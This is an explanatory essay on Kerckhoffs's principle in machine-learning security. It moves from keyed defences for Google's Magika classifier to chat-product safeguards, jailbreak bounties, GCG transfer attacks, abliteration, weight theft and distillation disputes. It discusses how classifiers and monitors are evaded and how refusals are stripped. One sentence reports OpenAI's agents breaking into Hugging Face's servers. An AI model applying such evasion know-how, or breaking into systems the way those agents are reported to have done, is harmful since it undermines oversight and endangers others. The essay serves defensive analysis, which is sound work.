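In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers. They said that a system should remain useful even if an enemy captured it, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they liked. Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

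Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access. They say a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed set of numbers that the system adds to the model's output. An attacker who knows that the model should return 0.81 and sees the system return 0.86 can work out that the secret number is 0.05.

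The hidden byte offsets in the researchers' experiment fail the second of these requirements, since test files were enough to narrow them down. An attacker also does not need to guess them exactly. If each of the three slices could start at any of 600 positions, there would be 216 million combinations, but a surrogate that starts reading a few bytes too late still receives nearly the same data as the target. By contrast, even the shortest AES key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a surrogate trained with an unrelated key does not come close to the target in this way.

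Replacing the key means choosing a new random one and retraining the network, which would have taken about a week on one graphics card for the first version of Magika. If only the key leaked, an attacker could train surrogates that used it, and would probably do about as well as against a target without a key. If the weights leaked too, the attacker would again have an exact copy of the model. In both cases, retraining with a new key would make the attacker's models out of date.

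An unpublished design is harder to replace than a random number. After Skylight's findings, BlackBerry Cylance had to rework its model and could not restore the old product's security by choosing another random number. An engineer can also leave a company knowing how its product works, and that knowledge stays useful as long as the company uses the design.

It is still unknown whether an attacker could extract Gmail's key through queries. Researchers had proposed keyed defences for image classifiers years earlier. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) warns that an attacker who can see the output of the keyed step could easily discover the key, or train a substitute for that step and compute gradients through it. Gmail's users cannot mount this attack because they never see the scrambled bytes. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret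 Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) assumes that the attacker cannot even see the model's output for inputs processed with the correct key. That assumption is too strong for Gmail, because a sender can learn something from whether a message arrives.

*Sitatapatra* (2019), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, makes a more modest claim. An attacker with access to one protected system can still find adversarial examples by observing its inputs and outputs, but these should not work on a system with a different key. This helps a company that sells many devices and can give each its own key. It helps Gmail less, because an attacker who finds an adversarial example by querying Gmail's classifier can use it on that same classifier.

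Athalye and colleagues say that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and submit queries. Nasr and colleagues' attackers knew the architecture and training method, and had similar data. But they prepared the attacks behind the 20% figure entirely on surrogates. The figure shows that the key works well against someone who practises on copies, which was the problem Google wanted to solve, and it is much weaker evidence about someone who can query Gmail repeatedly.

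### Whether to judge the model or the system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers have made things too easy for attackers. In a typical test, the attacker has unlimited access to an isolated model, and the defender can't use passwords, monitoring or the other protections around a real product, so only a nearly perfect model can pass. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's open-source toolbox for testing AI security either modify the model or filter its inputs.

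Their main example is a published attack on a hospital's access-monitoring model. An employee looks at a patient's record without permission and makes other requests to disguise it. To plan this, the employee needs much of the access log and the model itself, which the hospital's doctors and nurses would not normally be able to reach. Thirty percent of one week's log is about 24,749 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe only about 140 in a week. Someone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the model.

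Eykholt and colleagues also tested whether monitoring could catch attackers while they were still preparing an input. They used an image classifier with adversarial training and a detector that stored the last 50 queries. The detector caught 93 of 100 gradient attacks and 87 of 100 query attacks before they succeeded. It raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary inputs, the largest with 117,577 pictures. An attacker could avoid detection by sending enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones, but this would take longer and might cost more.

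This part of Eykholt and colleagues' argument has a weakness. They count every step of a gradient attack as a query that the defender can see, but anyone who had downloaded Magika could run those steps offline. They acknowledge that a robust model is necessary if the attacker arrives with a finished adversarial example.

An attacker may not need an exact copy to do that. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained a surrogate on only 100 labelled pictures of handwritten digits. Without querying the target, they altered pictures so that it reported a wrong digit of their choice in 66% of cases. Handwritten digits are an easy case and the alterations were fairly large, but a monitoring system would have had nothing to detect until the attack itself.

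Even so, Eykholt and colleagues are right that testing the model in isolation exaggerates what an attacker can do. Someone who fooled Magika still had to get past the signature check and the rules about extensions, and then get the recipient's computer to open the file. These obstacles work even when attackers know about them. Gmail's block on .exe files, for example, works even though anyone can discover it.

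Kerckhoffs's principle therefore allows a vendor to count every layer of protection when judging a system, as long as the vendor assumes that the attacker knows how each layer works. For Gmail, that would mean testing the complete path from sender to recipient against an attacker who knows everything but the key, then repeating the test with the key and weights revealed. The second test would show how much damage a leak could do before Google retrained the classifier. Nasr and colleagues' experiments cover parts of this, but their end-to-end test was a single demonstration that came before the keyed defence.

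### Publishing a security model

Google published Magika so that other people could use and improve it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and says the new version recognises over 200 file types. VirusTotal and abuse.ch, another service for malware researchers, have adopted Magika. Google released version 1.0 in November 2025, after Nasr and colleagues had shown what attackers could do with the earlier release.

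Nasr and colleagues argue that publishing such models lets researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study is weak evidence for this, because all ten worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and Google could have asked them to test a secret model. Publishing a good file classifier more clearly benefits everyone who needs one, whether or not outsiders find weaknesses in it.

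However, because Google used the same weights in public and in Gmail, the original release let attackers succeed 90% of the time. Without it, they would have succeeded 35% of the time, at least until they trained more surrogates. Google has since separated the two models, so it can continue to publish a useful classifier while running one with a secret key in Gmail. If the defence works as the tests suggest, the published model now gives attackers very little help against Gmail.

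The separation also limits what outsiders can check. A weakness they find in the public model may not exist in the private one, for the same reason attacks no longer transfer. They can't repeat the test that produced the 20% figure on the classifier Gmail uses. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require Google to publish the private weights, but public knowledge of the method is a poor substitute for independent tests of the product.

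Organisations that install the public version are in the position Gmail was in before the defence, because attackers can download the same weights and practise on an exact copy. Google has released the code for the defence, and Nasr and colleagues have withheld their attack code to avoid helping criminals. But a key is useful only with a network trained to use it, and Google has not released its proprietary training data. The researchers collected about 20 million files to train their surrogates, and Google's training data for version 1.0 takes up more than three terabytes. A small email provider could install Magika in minutes, but giving it its own key would require a collection of files and some expertise in machine learning.

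## Chat and agent products: copied weights without the product's safeguards

A criminal who downloaded Magika, a program that sorts files, could gain from it only by attacking a product that used it. But a large language model answers questions, writes computer code and carries out tasks, so someone who copies its weights can misuse the copy without interacting with the original product.

### The parts of a language-model product

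Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant, and a customer asks which painkillers she can take with a blood thinner. The product first puts a system prompt in front of her question, which is a set of instructions from the company, such as "discuss only medicines we sell" and "send urgent cases to a doctor". An input filter, often a second model, checks the question for forbidden subjects. The language model then writes an answer, and an output filter checks it. The assistant can also use tools to look up stock and place orders, but the ordering software refuses more than two packs per customer, whatever the model requests. Account monitoring looks for patterns in her requests over several weeks.

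In the formula S(x) = g(f(t(x))), the system prompt and input filter are part of t, and the output filter and tool limits are part of g. Account monitoring depends on the user's history, h. An agent, a product that works through a task in many steps, repeats this process because the result of each tool call becomes part of the model's next input.

Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. An exact model copy includes this safeguard, because it is in the weights, but none of the product's other protections. Attackers who copied the models in Chrome and Cylance found the product's verdict harder to predict without its other parts, but for a language model, the missing protections make misuse easier.

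Some attackers still need the original. In a prompt injection attack, for example, the attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads for its user. The attacker wants to mislead the victim's agent, so a copy is useful only for practice, as with the earlier products.

### What two filters added

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give answers its developer has forbidden. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

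The researchers started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of both kinds, which the researchers varied using translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If the company changes the list, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

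To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the estimate could be off by a third or more. They had to get the prototype to answer ten questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful participant got six answers at full detail, counting all their attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product.

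One reported attack at first seemed to have succeeded completely, because an error in the surrounding software could deliver up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker practising on perfect copies of the model and both classifiers would have missed this error, because it was in the code connecting them.

Sharma and colleagues then ran a sample of the participants' prompts against systems with different parts switched on.

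| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without trained refusals | About 16% |
| Model with trained refusals | About 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even without safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many participants had reworded their questions so heavily that the meaning changed. Refusals lowered this rate by about two percentage points, and the classifiers removed nearly all the rest. This comparison understates the effect of refusals, since the participants had written their prompts for a model that already refused harmful requests.

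A later version used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. On jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The 86% is higher than the 14% in the table because the researchers had kept only attempts that worked on a model that does not refuse requests. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, these tests were automated, and no large group of paid attackers had tried to break this version.

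### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, found a gap in the older design. Its output classifier never saw the request, and the meaning of some answers is clear only to a reader who knows the question. They replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

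They recovered the cost, and much more, with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it calculates long lists of internal numbers. The probe multiplies these by weights of its own and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. For one mid-sized model, the paper puts this at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. The probe watches every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, a full classifier examines the conversation too, and the system uses

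final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score).

In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic. The probe and the classifier also made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, which helps when checks are combined because one can catch what another misses.

The researchers compared four systems, again by paying people to attack them. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions.

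| System | Cost of the safeguards, compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

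The saving in cost is beyond doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row rests on a single vulnerability. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, the chance of finding one or none is

e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12,

so luck could explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of that improvement therefore came before the new design.

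Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of attempts. Participants had found none for the third system either, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI have also attacked versions of these safeguards, but the rates in the tables come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

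### What copied weights leave behind

Someone who runs copied weights on their own computers has no system prompt, filters or account monitoring to deal with. They can also leave out the probe, because although it reads numbers from inside the model, it is a separate calculation.

A copy of the weights includes the model's trained refusals, but further training can remove them. A model can evidently be capable without refusing anything, since Anthropic's researchers used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, with no training in refusal, to write harmful examples and to set the standard for a detailed answer. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that people also strip the safety constraints from published models, a practice known as "abliteration". Justin Cappos, a computer-security professor at New York University, told CBS that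 the safeguards of such models are "effectively meaningless". That is true for anyone determined to remove them, but a casual user of an unmodified copy will still meet refusals.

A copy also gives better answers than a jailbroken product. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that could get past older classifiers. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and the other lowered it to 49%, while someone holding the weights would get the full 74.2%.

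The advantage of unguarded weights over the guarded product grows with the length of the task. Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who needs help with a series of steps and gets a detailed answer to each with probability 0.6, the rate of their best participant. In a simplified version with ten independent steps, all requiring detailed answers, the chance of getting every answer is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An attacker with unguarded weights is limited only by what the model knows. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and the researchers call their own calculation illustrative.

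The vendor also can't see how the copied model is misused. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this only because the requests passed through its servers.

Many companies nevertheless publish weights on purpose, and these open-weight models have legitimate uses that depend on the absence of such safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to reverse-engineer the attack. Safeguards on the leading closed models misclassified this work as an attempt to write an exploit, so the company turned to open-weight models. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against banning open weights. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders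 need models as capable as the attackers'.

### Attacks prepared on open models

Open weights also let attackers compute gradients. In 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced GCG, the gradient-guided search later used against Magika. GCG's developers used open-weight chatbots to find strings of text that overcame refusals, then tried the same strings on closed products. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but very rarely on Claude 2.

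At the time, such a string mainly had to overcome the target model's refusals. In a product with classifiers, the request must also pass one check and the answer another. An attack on a file classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier gives the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds only if the attacker receives the forbidden answer, which the product can inspect first. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the jailbreaks that their output classifier mitigates. Their classifiers cover only weapons, however, and a product still relies mainly on the model's refusals for subjects that no filter covers, so transfer attacks may remain useful there.

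Attacks developed on an imitation of the target may transfer better than attacks developed on an unrelated open model. Wallace and colleagues found that, for translation services, training a model on the target's answers roughly doubled the share of attacks that also worked on the target. If Chinese companies trained open-weight models on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, they may have given attackers a better surrogate for Claude, though the dispute so far has not been about this risk.

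### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy of the model. The best-known case of a leaked large language model is Meta's LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Someone posted it online about a week later. So many people had authorised copies that nobody had to break into Meta.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, defined by the attackers that each should be able to stop.

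| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the software through which employees use the model. They also include confidential computing, which applies the idea of a trusted execution environment to a data centre, protecting the weights from administrators and from anyone who has taken over their accounts.

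The size of a large model helps the defender. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the servers that hold them are limited to sending out one megabyte per second. A thief who used the entire allowance would need more than 11 days to copy the weights, and the vendor would have that long to notice. The limit hardly affects customers, since an answer is only a few kilobytes of text.

Anthropic announced limits of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, along with a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access. It aimed these measures mainly at capable attackers outside governments, so it did not claim they would stop the state agencies at SL4 and SL5. Outsiders have less evidence about how well these measures work than about how well chatbots resist jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and several organisations have reported doing so, but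 only the company can let someone test how it stores its weights.

### Disputes over distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives the imitator a surrogate model. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. RAND rates extraction as fairly easy where a vendor has no access controls or query limits.

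In January 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data to train a rival model. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba in June. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers many kinds of misuse. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the report names at least seven Chinese laboratories.

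| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Period | Date of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | September 2026 |
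| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | September 2026 |

If both figures for Alibaba are right and complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or more than two million a day. Anthropic had identified the campaign by then, so finding it was evidently not enough to stop it. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

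The September report also alleges that Moonshot departed from ordinary extraction by forwarding nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days and showing them the answers as the work of its Kimi model. In February, Anthropic had described huge numbers of near-identical prompts as a hallmark of distillation. Real customers' questions don't repeat in this way, so they should be harder to recognise. The customers did not know where their data was going. One uploaded Chinese surveillance records that ended up with Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

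Anthropic based its February accusations on IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says details of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its product plans. This would be strong evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

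The US government supports the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory of 8 September, names six companies and lists the models that several of them allegedly copied. It says the Chinese government was probably aware. The dates it gives for DeepSeek can't all be right. It places DeepSeek's copying between late 2024 and mid-2025 and says the copying helped train R1 and V3. But the list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September, months after R1 appeared at the start of the year. DeepSeek later updated its models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

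China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, it called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, and said American developers had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry did not address whose accounts Anthropic had found. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to requests made outside business hours. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that the six companies in the advisory did not immediately respond either. On the earlier claim about Alibaba, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who said that America wanted to "kick away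 the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

Other critics, including Elon Musk, called Anthropic hypocritical because it had trained Claude on other people's writing. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes Musk. According to OpenAI's account in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Musk admitted under cross-examination that his own company, xAI, had trained on OpenAI's output. The charge of hypocrisy affects who deserves sympathy but is not evidence about whether the campaigns took place.

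The counts also measure only the imitators' effort, not how much they gained. The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and says that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. But in Jagielski and colleagues' work on images, the target's answers added only half a percentage point of accuracy to what public labels could provide. Finding the equivalent figure for a chatbot would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers.

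Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a model trained on collected answers learns to refuse only if it trains on refusals, and it doesn't inherit the vendor's filters and monitoring. Its developer can still add safeguards, which may differ from the original's. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and its warning is a prediction that would be easy to test on the models that are now public.

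Vendors have responded with stricter identity checks and by sharing information about suspicious accounts. The advisory also suggests giving suspected imitators less reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. Safeguards can at least redirect an imitator. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, when its defences proved too difficult, and turned to an older Claude model. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win this contest.

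### Exposed prompts and product code

A leaked system prompt or product code gives an outsider part of the system without the model. Prompts are hard to keep secret because the model receives them as text and may repeat them to a user. Anthropic and xAI have published prompts from their chatbots. A vendor that follows Kerckhoffs's principle should write every prompt as if users will read it and keep passwords and keys out of prompts.

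In March 2026, a release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accidentally included some of its internal source code. Anthropic blamed a packaging error and said that the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. An agent's code can show which tools it has, which actions need the user's permission and what the program checks before it acts. An attacker can't generate answers or compute gradients from the code alone. The code is most useful to someone planning a prompt injection, who needs to know what another person's agent will do with the text it reads. An attacker who also had the model's weights could get from the leaked code much of what they would need to turn an exact copy of the model into an exact copy of the system.

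The 2025 bounty programme gives some idea of how well a product can withstand attackers who know its design. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants, and they still found no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic withheld some details from the published paper for security reasons, and a leak of the code might expose those details.
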